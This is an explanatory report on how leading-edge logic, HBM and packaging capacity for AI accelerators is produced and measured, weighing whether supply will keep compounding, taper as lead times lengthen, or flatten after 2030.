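# Expansion of leading-edge chip, packaging and memory production capacity after 2030

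## How AI accelerators are made and how their output is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each package holds one or more logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the logic chips fast enough to keep them busy. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory so closely that they work as one device.

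Only a handful of firms can make these parts, and most large AI companies want more accelerators than they can buy. The computing power the world can add each year therefore depends largely on how fast those firms expand their factories. Most of the hard evidence on that expansion covers 2023 to 2028. Statements about the 2030s are extrapolations, and judging them takes some knowledge of how firms make accelerators and how analysts count them.

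### From blank wafer to finished package

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the process. The designer sends a file with the chip's physical layout to the fab, the factory that will make the chip, and specialists turn the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab covers the wafer with a layer of material and a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, and etches away the parts the pattern leaves bare. It repeats this with new layers and patterns, forming first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps. For the finest patterns, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

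A wafer stays whole on the production line, so all the chips on it advance together. Machines then cut it into rectangular dies and test each one. The share of dies that work is the yield. The *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts yields at 50–85% for the most advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies. Accelerator dies are among the largest made.

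Memory makers produce DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on their own wafers. To make HBM, they stack DRAM dies and connect them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. They ship the finished stacks to TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips.

TSMC's main packaging method is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than conventional packaging allows. The package then goes through functional tests and "burn-in", a trial at extreme temperatures and voltages. The packaging yield is about 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS. A failed package also wastes the good logic dies and memory inside it.

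These losses enter the formula that Epoch AI uses to get from accelerators back to wafers:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a wafer has room for 60 dies, 70% of them work, and 97% of packages survive. One wafer then gives about 41 single-die accelerators, or about 20 of a design that needs two dies each. A million of the two-die accelerators would take about 49,000 wafers. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 wafers of its 3 nm generation in the last quarter of 2025.

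### Who makes each part

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but do not manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all of their logic dies. Analysts often put its share of the world's advanced logic capacity at about 90%, and Epoch AI uses a range of 85–95%. Samsung and Intel are its main rivals. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of accelerators in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

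HBM comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, put SK Hynix's share at about 60%. TSMC packages nearly all high-end accelerators. Both TSMC and the memory makers depend on the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines.

Making an accelerator requires several inputs, so the scarcest one limits output, and the scarcest input can change quickly. Packaging was the tightest input from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and by the second half of 2025 HBM had become the main constraint. A forecast that follows only one input can therefore easily go wrong.

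### Weeks to produce, years to expand

Making an accelerator takes months. In March 2026, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The HBM must be ready when packaging begins, so its makers must also finish it at least 8 weeks before the accelerator ships.

These are rough industry averages, and Epoch AI gives two figures for logic. Its *FAQ* gives 12 weeks. Its fuller methodology uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, but counts from when the wafer is finished, so it excludes time on the fab line. The choice matters for working out which quarter's wafers went into which quarter's accelerators, but hardly matters for supply in the 2030s.

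Adding capacity is much slower. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and then another one to two years, in remarks reproduced by SemiWiki, a site that covers the chip industry. Memory is not much quicker. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* puts the time to construct and equip a new plant at two years or more, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* judges that SK Hynix's planned plants are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027. (CIGI and CSIS are think tanks, in Canada and the United States.)

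Wei's two periods add up to three to five years. If they still hold, a manufacturer that wants useful output from a new logic fab in 2031 must decide to build it between 2026 and 2028. Until a new fab is ready, the manufacturer can only get more out of its existing lines or switch them from other products to AI. Logic lines can be switched because phone, PC and networking chips use the same ones, and AI companies can outbid the other customers. There is little advanced packaging capacity left to switch, because AI already uses most of it.

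### The units

The usual measure of a factory's capacity is how many 300 mm wafers it can process per month. This works for logic, memory and packaging, since CoWoS packaging is also done on wafers. It doesn't show how much computing power the factory's output provides, because accelerator designs differ in how many dies they need and how much computing each die can do.

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's small TPU v5e totaled about 375,000 in the second quarter of 2024, equivalent to only about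 74,000 H100e.

The number of chips shipped and their total computing power can thus grow at quite different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

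H100e is limited because it is based on chips' paper specifications. Epoch AI also built an index of how well chips actually run AI agents. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, compared with 2.6-fold in plain 8-bit computing. Growth in H100e may therefore understate growth in at least some kinds of useful work.

The remaining unit is the gigawatt, meaning enough accelerators and supporting chips to fill a data center that draws one gigawatt. To convert chips to gigawatts, analysts multiply each chip's maximum power draw by a factor that covers servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI uses a factor of 2.5 and finds that running every accelerator sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Elsewhere it uses roughly 2, so gigawatt figures for the same chips can differ by a quarter. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 1,750 with the larger factor, so a gigawatt is about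 570,000 H100s.

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 900,000 per gigawatt. Leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that continued, a gigawatt of chips from 2031 would do about five times the computing of a gigawatt from 2026, and computing would grow quickly even if the number of gigawatts added each year stayed the same.

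### Capacity, output and stock

Capacity is how fast a factory could produce at a given moment. Output is what it produces over a year. The stock is all the chips in use. News reports often mix up these measures, and the differences between them are large when growth is fast.

TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. The later rate is equivalent to 780,000–900,000 wafers a year, but accelerators shipped in 2025 used only about 580,000–625,000 because TSMC was still adding capacity for most of that year. Treating the year-end capacity as the year's output would therefore overstate it by about 40%.

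Output differs even more from the stock in operation. Cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of it was running because data centers need time to install new chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

The stock of accelerators in use can grow even when annual output is constant. Suppose 10 million are in use at the start and manufacturers ship 10 million more every year. The stock rises to 20 million after one year (a 100% increase), then to 30 million (50%), 40 million (33%) and 50 million (25%), so its percentage growth falls every year. The stock stops growing once retirements equal shipments. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its Nvidia sales estimates gives a likely lifespan of three to six years. If every accelerator lasted five, the stock in this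 example would level off at 50 million.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for computing, which are both right but measure different things. The total stock has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, while the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. From here on, "growth" means growth in yearly output, in H100e, unless the text names the stock.

### What growth in output consists of

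Yearly output of computing is the number of wafers that fabs produce, times the share of those wafers that goes to AI, times the computing power that each AI wafer yields. Growth therefore splits the same way:

growth in accelerator output = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in computing per wafer

Each term is a yearly multiple, so 15% growth counts as 1.15. The equation is true by definition, but using it makes forecasters state where the growth comes from.

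Dean assumed that leading-edge wafer capacity was growing by about 15% a year and computing per unit of chip area by about 35%, which multiply to 1.55× a year. Matching the recent pace of 2.5× would also require AI's share of wafers to grow by about 60% a year, which can't last because the share can't exceed 100%. Once the share stops growing, output grows 1.55× a year unless fabs expand faster or chips improve faster. Dean forecast a similar slowdown, with production of AI chips (wafer capacity and AI's share of it combined) growing 1.65× a year through 2027 and then about 1.25× as wafers ran short. His forecast, made in April 2025, put the stock at the end of that year at 18 million H100e, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later estimated.

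The same equation applies to HBM and packaging, each with its own wafers and shares. The slowest of the three inputs (logic chips, HBM and packaging) limits how many accelerators can be made.

### The years after 2030 and the three possible outcomes

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on continued growth in computing power, which some analysts expect to slow around 2030. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that the leading AI companies cannot keep outgrowing the world's supply. OpenAI has been multiplying its computing power by about four each year, and Anthropic has probably grown faster still, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the two companies together hold 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than the rest, they will use about 80% of it within five years, by roughly the end of 2030. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Continuing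 to grow fourfold each year would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, because chips will keep improving and even flat spending would add to the stock of computing power for years.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

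Growth after 2030 could take one of three paths. *Compounding* means yearly growth in accelerator output stays near its recent rate. *Tapering* means the rate falls slowly over many years. *Flattening* means the rate drops to a low level within two or three years. The growth rates below are invented to show how much output would differ between these paths, and they assume the recent pace lasts until 2030.

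| | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | Output in 2035 (2030 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 98 |
| Tapering | 2.2× | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 15 |
| Flattening | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.1× | 2.4 |

Flattening would affect the stock of computing power in use less than it would affect output. Based on the figures in the table, that stock would still grow about sixfold between 2030 and 2035, assuming every accelerator is retired after five years.

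## The view that supply will keep compounding

Optimists about chip supply argue that when accelerators are scarce, AI companies pay more for them and order further ahead, which gives manufacturers the money and a reason to expand. Since 2023, analysts have named one hard limit on supply after another, and each time manufacturers relieved it or customers found a way around it. If that continues into the 2030s, yearly output could keep growing at roughly its recent rate of 2.5× a year.

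### Why shortages should bring more supply

The argument is strongest at the far end of the supply chain, where scarce equipment costs little compared with the data center capacity it makes possible. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion. The EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips each year cost about $1.2 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, that gigawatt would cost AI companies at most 2.4% more, and less in practice because the machines work for many years.

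Finished chips are different. Patel put Anthropic's revenue at about $20 billion a year and its computing costs at $13–14 billion. A company with those finances can't absorb a doubling of chip prices unless its customers also pay more. An optimist would answer that customers will pay more, because AI's potential value far exceeds its current revenue. In its August 2024 study of the limits to AI scaling, Epoch AI noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. If AI could replace even a modest part of that labor, spending trillions on fabs and lithography machines would pay off.

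So far prices have moved as the argument predicts. By Patel's figures, owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. If newer chips were plentiful, its rental price should have fallen to about $1 an hour by 2026. But some AI labs signed two- and three-year contracts at up to $2.40, because they couldn't get enough new chips and because better models can do more valuable work on older chips.

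Buyers also commit earlier. According to Patel, Nvidia has a large allocation at TSMC partly because it placed non-cancellable orders, possibly with deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. These commitments matter because a fab approved today will sell its chips three to five years from now, and the manufacturer's main worry is that the demand will be gone by then.

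Suppliers have responded after a delay. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and put off building new fabs. They began building within three to six months of prices rising, although Patel expected no significant new space for machines until late 2027 or 2028. TSMC built an average of four new fabs a year from 2017 to 2024 and planned nine new phases in 2026, according to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報's *AI丨台積電料全球半導體市場今年突破1萬億美元* (2026). In July 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for its own sales growth that year to over 40%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises sales growth estimate to over 40% for 2026* (2026).

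One weakness in this argument is that much of what AI companies are willing to pay goes to firms that don't build logic fabs or lithography machines. Memory makers and Nvidia have charged what the market would bear, but Patel said that TSMC was not raising its prices and that ASML had never raised the price of a machine by more than the machine had improved. Patel also described caution building up along the supply chain, with Nvidia planning for a little less than the AI labs want and its suppliers planning for even less. This is somewhat encouraging for optimists, since caution may disappear faster than a physical limit would.

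### The limits that gave way

After TSMC relieved the packaging shortage, electricity became the best-known limit. When grids couldn't connect data centers quickly enough, companies installed gas turbines on site. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that companies could similarly get around a future shortage of EUV machines by making accelerators in older 7 nm fabs, which can run without them.

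Dylan Patel thought old fabs could be used to make AI chips if computing became valuable enough, but that this was unlikely on a large scale. These fabs could add some supply, but much less than their wafer counts imply. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so a model has to run across more chips, and data moves between chips far more slowly than within one. For two recent models, Patel put the practical gap between successive Nvidia generations at around 20-fold, although their specifications suggest two- or threefold.

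A bigger problem with the track record is that the limits overcome so far were mostly the easy ones. Packaging lines, power plants and data centers are all easier to build than leading-edge fabs. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, a fraction of the time a new fab needs.

### Epoch AI's estimate from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether there would be enough chips for the largest AI training runs to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Its model had these steps:

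1. Production of accelerator dies grows by 30–100% a year. The range reflected TSMC's packaging plans, forecasts for HBM, and demand forecasts from TSMC and AMD, which Epoch AI converted to volume growth of roughly 35% and 60% a year.
2. Each new chip is faster, by 44% a year.
3. Chips accumulate into a stock, subject to a ceiling set by wafer supply. Epoch AI assumed 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers per month, growing 5–20% a year, with about 20% of them going to data center GPUs.
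4. One AI company owns 10–40% of the stock and uses about 80% of its share for training.

Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100e would be available for a single training run in 2030, with an 80% range of 20 to 400 million. Most of the uncertainty came from packaging and HBM, which it expected to limit production before logic wafers did. The limit on wafer supply made little difference by 2030. The two million H100s then expected for 2024 needed about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's 5 nm-generation capacity.

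Two years later, most of these assumptions look sound or slightly low. The outcomes in the table are later estimates by Epoch AI itself.

| | Assumed or expected in August 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 shipments in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | About 2.7 million, including the related H200 |
| Growth in packaging capacity | 30–100% a year | About 85% during 2025 |
| Growth in output, in H100e | 1.9–2.9× a year (steps 1 and 2 combined) | About 2.5× a year since 2024 |
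| Tightest inputs | Packaging and HBM | Packaging until early 2025, then HBM |

If one training run can use a fifth of the world's accelerators, a run using 100 million H100e implies a world stock of about 500 million. The stock was about 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 1.9× a year to get there by the end of 2030. The low and high ends of the headline range would need growth of about 1.4× and 2.5× a year. The most recent yearly figure is 2.6×, so supply would reach the top of the range if that pace held for another four years.

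Epoch AI was also right that logic would not be the first bottleneck, but most of the spare capacity that finding relied on is now gone. According to Patel's reconstruction, Google went back to TSMC for more wafers in late 2025 and learned that TSMC was sold out and could perhaps find 5–10% more for 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, projected that the installed stock would grow 2.3× a year to 2030. It extended existing trends and considered what might break them, such as a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation or supply bottlenecks, but found none of these reasons compelling. Extending trends is a reasonable way to forecast five years ahead, when many of the fabs involved are already planned or under construction. It is a weaker guide to 2035, because nobody has yet had to order most of the machines for that year's output.

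One argument in the report extends well past 2030. Theoretical work suggests that AI hardware could improve at least another 50-fold. At 40% a year, that improvement would take more than eleven years, so better chips could keep adding to growth until the mid-2030s even if wafer supply slowed.

### What buyers want and what suppliers forecast

According to Patel and his interviewer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt of new computing every week by 2030, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029.

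Altman's target of 52 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2030 is less extreme than it sounds. Patel expected OpenAI to get about a quarter of the current-generation Nvidia chips deployed in 2026. If it also got a quarter of world supply in 2030, its 52 gigawatts would require a world total of about 208, close to the 200 that Patel thinks the world's EUV machines could support if they were all used for AI. He expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI computing since 2022 at 72%, which suggests about 28 gigawatts worldwide. Growing from 28 to 208 gigawatts in four years requires an increase of 65% a year. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, computing would grow about 2.3× a year, slightly slower than it has recently.

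Musk's target is much further from current supply. Within two or three years, it would give one customer more than three times the world's 2026 additions.

Neither target is good evidence of what suppliers will do. OpenAI gains if manufacturers build too much, because chips get cheaper and the manufacturers bear the cost of idle fabs. Musk's SpaceX would earn money from launching data centers. Ambitious targets also help both companies raise capital. Patel also has a commercial interest, since his firm sells data about these shortages.

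TSMC has more to lose from an exaggerated forecast because it pays for idle fabs, though a growing market also helps it justify its spending to investors. In May 2026, it raised its forecast for worldwide chip sales in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, with AI and high-performance computing accounting for 55% (Lee, 2026, *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*).

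That forecast gives little support to the compounding view. TSMC also expected sales to pass $1 trillion in 2026, so reaching $1.5 trillion in 2030 would take growth of only about 11% a year. Higher forecasts soon followed. In June, the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics predicted about $1.5 trillion for 2026 and nearly $1.9 trillion for 2027, according to *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026). An executive at SEMI, which represents chip-equipment makers and so has an interest in high forecasts, expected more than $2 trillion by 2030, according to *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

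These are also forecasts of revenue, which can rise without more chips. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics expected sales to grow by nearly 90% in 2026. New fabs can't explain a jump that large in one year, but higher prices can, and Patel said the price of memory had tripled. The revisions are good evidence that the industry underestimated demand, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it can make more chips.

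### Growth taken from other products

The compounding view's main weakness is that its evidence comes from years when AI could take capacity from phones, PCs and other products. TSMC projected that demand for accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82% a year. If leading-edge capacity grew 15% a year, as Dean assumed, it rose only 1.75-fold over the same period. AI's share of that capacity must then have risen about sixfold, which can't go on for long.

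Memory followed a similar path. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that HBM volume was expected to double or triple in a year, largely because manufacturers were switching capacity from ordinary DRAM. Patel said in 2026 that no more capacity could be shifted away from phones and PCs. That seems too strong for memory, since he also estimated that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of demand.

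Some growth does come from better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year. But some of the gain per chip comes from putting more silicon in each package. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies where the H100 has one, so it also uses more wafer area.

If AI's share stops rising around 2030 and computing per wafer keeps improving by 35% a year, as Dean assumed, output could grow 2.5× a year only if wafer production grew about 85% a year. Epoch AI found that TSMC's total wafer capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023 while its capital spending grew 15%. It used that ratio to estimate that 50% growth in spending would bring 27% growth in capacity. At the same ratio, 85% growth in capacity would require spending to grow about 160% a year, or more than a hundredfold in five years.

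The rule is rough, and it comes from a decade when TSMC had less reason to expand quickly. TSMC now plans to expand capacity for its newest generations by 70% a year through 2028, although new generations always start small. Even so, the gap is so large that higher prices alone are unlikely to close it. For supply to keep compounding through the 2030s, chips would probably also have to improve much faster than they do now. Epoch AI says large-scale automation of research could push AI development above its current trend, and chip design might benefit too.

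### What would refute it after 2030

A slowdown in output would count against the argument about prices only if accelerators stayed expensive. If demand for AI collapsed, prices and production would fall together, and that would not show whether suppliers could have kept up.

The years 2031 and 2032 should provide a fair test, because fabs that manufacturers approved during the shortages of 2026 and 2027 should be producing by then. The compounding view would be wrong if growth in H100e output stayed below 2× in both years while manufacturers were sold out and old accelerators still rented for well above their cost. Two years would be long enough to rule out a pause between chip generations.

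Wafer production figures could settle the question sooner. Suppliers will not have responded strongly enough if leading-edge wafer production is still growing by 20% a year or less in 2031, after five years of high prices, or if delivery dates keep slipping even when customers offer TSMC and ASML large deposits. If output growth drops to about 1.5× as soon as AI's share of wafers stops rising, that would show that the rapid growth of the 2020s depended on AI taking capacity from other products, which it can do only once.

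## The view that growth will taper as lead times lengthen

A second view is that high prices will keep bringing new capacity, but each expansion will take longer than the last. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made this case in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025. They wrote about the computing that one AI company can use, with OpenAI as their example, so their argument needs some adapting to apply to the global chip supply.

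### Investing in stages

Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, and it would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for a smaller increase first, perhaps tenfold, and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The second phase of Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

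Larger stages also need slower kinds of project. An AI company can rent a thousand GPUs within days, but it has to wait months for a delivery of tens of thousands. Beyond that, someone must build data centers, power plants and eventually fabs. Edelman and Ho estimated how long each of these takes, from planning the project to using the result:

| What has to happen | Company's investment in computing | Lead time |
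|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes two years. The new machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and reaching a good yield takes the rest. Building a new fab takes about three years, judging by TSMC's plans in Arizona, plus time for permits and other preparation.

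From the first row to the last, investment increases tenfold four times and the lead time grows by four to five years, which gives the paper's rule of roughly one extra year per tenfold increase. The lead time grows unevenly, though. Going from upgrading a fab to building a new one adds two to three years for a single tenfold increase, and this step matters most for the 2030s.

### What an extra year per tenfold does to growth

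Edelman and Ho assumed that OpenAI's computing was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. They based the rate on OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 2.2). If it takes a year longer, growth slows to about 1.8× a year (10^(1/3.9)).

The authors conclude that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The simple calculation doesn't give that date. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfolds, so one extra year for each delays the cluster by less than two years. The article describes the delays as ones that "accumulate" but gives no formula, which leaves the rule open to at least three readings:

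| Reading of the rule | Growth in the value of computing | $1 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold takes one year longer than on the old trend | Drops to 1.8× a year and stays there | Late 2032 |
| The full lead time at $1 trillion, about five years, comes on top of the old trend | Not specified | About 2035 |
| Each 2.2× step takes one year plus all the lead time added since $15 billion | 2.2× at first, 1.5× at $150 billion, 1.3× at $1.5 trillion | Late 2035 |

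Adding the full lead time counts some of the delay twice, because projects at OpenAI's 2025 scale already took two to three years and the 2.2× trend includes that. Assuming that each tenfold increase takes longer than the one before fits the word "accumulate" better, and it is the only reading in which growth keeps slowing. If each tenfold increase takes a year longer than the trend implies, the growth rate drops once and then stays constant, which is not really tapering.

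The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Elsewhere the article assumes that lead times rise by a year for each tenfold increase, but near the end it calls a rise of 4 months "instead of 8 months" plausible. On the simple reading, growth would be 1.9× a year with an eight-month rise and about 2.0× with a four-month rise. If every step lengthens, the trillion-dollar cluster would come in 2034 with an eight-month rise and in 2032 with a four-month rise. The table of lead times supports a year better than eight months.

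These rates measure spending in dollars. Computing grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more computing every year, and Epoch AI estimates that improvement at about 30% a year. If spending grows 1.8× a year, computing grows about 2.3×, slightly less than the recent 2.5× annual growth in world computing output. Spending growth of 1.3× would increase computing by about 1.7× a year, which would be a real slowdown.

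### Whether investors have to wait

Anthropic's expansion is a good test of the first premise. The company announced a $50 billion investment in US computing in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion for data centers at five sites.

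The lenders planned to release the TPU loans in about 16 parts over a little more than a year, but each release depends on racks arriving, so that the lenders always have enough equipment as collateral. The releases don't have to wait for results on what the previous racks earned.

However, the lenders were also relying on Broadcom and Google. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for most of the supported debt. So some investors will accept the risk that an AI company's future revenue falls short, but most of this money was backed by an older and richer firm.

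Investors can also learn about returns before new capacity opens, because AI companies earn money from the capacity they already have. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. Edelman and Ho conceded that investors might find ways to judge returns without waiting for deployment, such as better benchmarks or scaling laws for economic productivity.

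Long lead times slow growth much less if investors can fund each stage before the previous one is finished, because growth depends on the interval between the starts of successive stages. Suppose each stage multiplies computing by ten and takes four years. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, computing grows 1.8× a year. If it starts when the previous one is half finished, computing grows 3.2× a year, even though each stage still takes four years.

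### How far preparation can shorten projects

The best-known fast project is the first phase of Colossus, which xAI finished in 122 days. Edelman and Ho themselves cite it as evidence that lead times can shrink, since they would normally expect a project of that scale to take about two years. xAI was this fast partly because it started with an existing building, which BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies as a former Electrolux factory. Other companies can do the same only where a suitable building and enough power are available.

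Larger data centers have also been built quickly. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives build times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites, based on Epoch AI's data. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI projected it would be finished around January 2028, about three years after work began.

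These build times cover only part of what Edelman and Ho mean by lead time. Epoch AI starts counting when builders visibly clear land or begin construction, so earlier work on permits and power contracts isn't counted. Edelman and Ho concede that some of that work can happen before the funding. Anthropic's lenders financed developers that already had sites, permits and access to power, and those developers could build in parallel.

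Prepared sites are limited, though, and there are signs they are running short. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter with an interest in the subject, reports that developers could often get a powered site in two to three years in 2024, but that by 2026 grid power took four to seven years in many of the main AI markets. According to a filing it cites, the developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up one project by four months. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, but the tapering view does predict longer queues.

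A chipmaker could prepare in a similar way by putting up a fab building before it orders most of the machines. The remaining lead time might then be close to the two years that Edelman and Ho give for an upgrade, if the machines were available. But the chipmaker would have to pay for a building that might stand empty.

### Growth since September 2025

So far, spending has sped up. If OpenAI's spending on computing had kept growing 2.2× a year from mid-2025, it would have reached about $29 billion a year by mid-2026, or about $23 billion at 1.8×. But OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in computing spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic.

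The large cloud companies haven't slowed their capital spending either. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected from the trend. If the trend continues, they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Growth in the largest data centers looks more like a delay than a taper. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3× a year since August 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expected two new sites to bring the record back to trend by early 2028. If those sites open on time, longer projects will have caused a pause rather than a lasting slowdown, but Epoch AI warns that delays are more likely than early openings.

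This evidence counts against the slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected to start soon after 2025. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because AI companies have mostly been using chips from fabs that already existed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of those chips. The two- to three-year increase in lead time that comes with new fabs has not yet fully affected any company's growth.

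*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's spending forecasts into computing power and finds that growth stays close to the historical rate until about 2028, then slows. In the paper's model, this slowdown means that AI systems that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model assumes that computing power limits research progress, so it rules out a rapid acceleration from AI doing the research.

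A later investor document also suggests that growth will slow. According to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, OpenAI planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI illustrates the company's forecast with a figure of about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027. From that level, capacity would need to grow only 36% a year to reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. With chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, computing power would still grow about 1.9× a year. The plan is also far more modest than Altman's wish for a new gigawatt every week.

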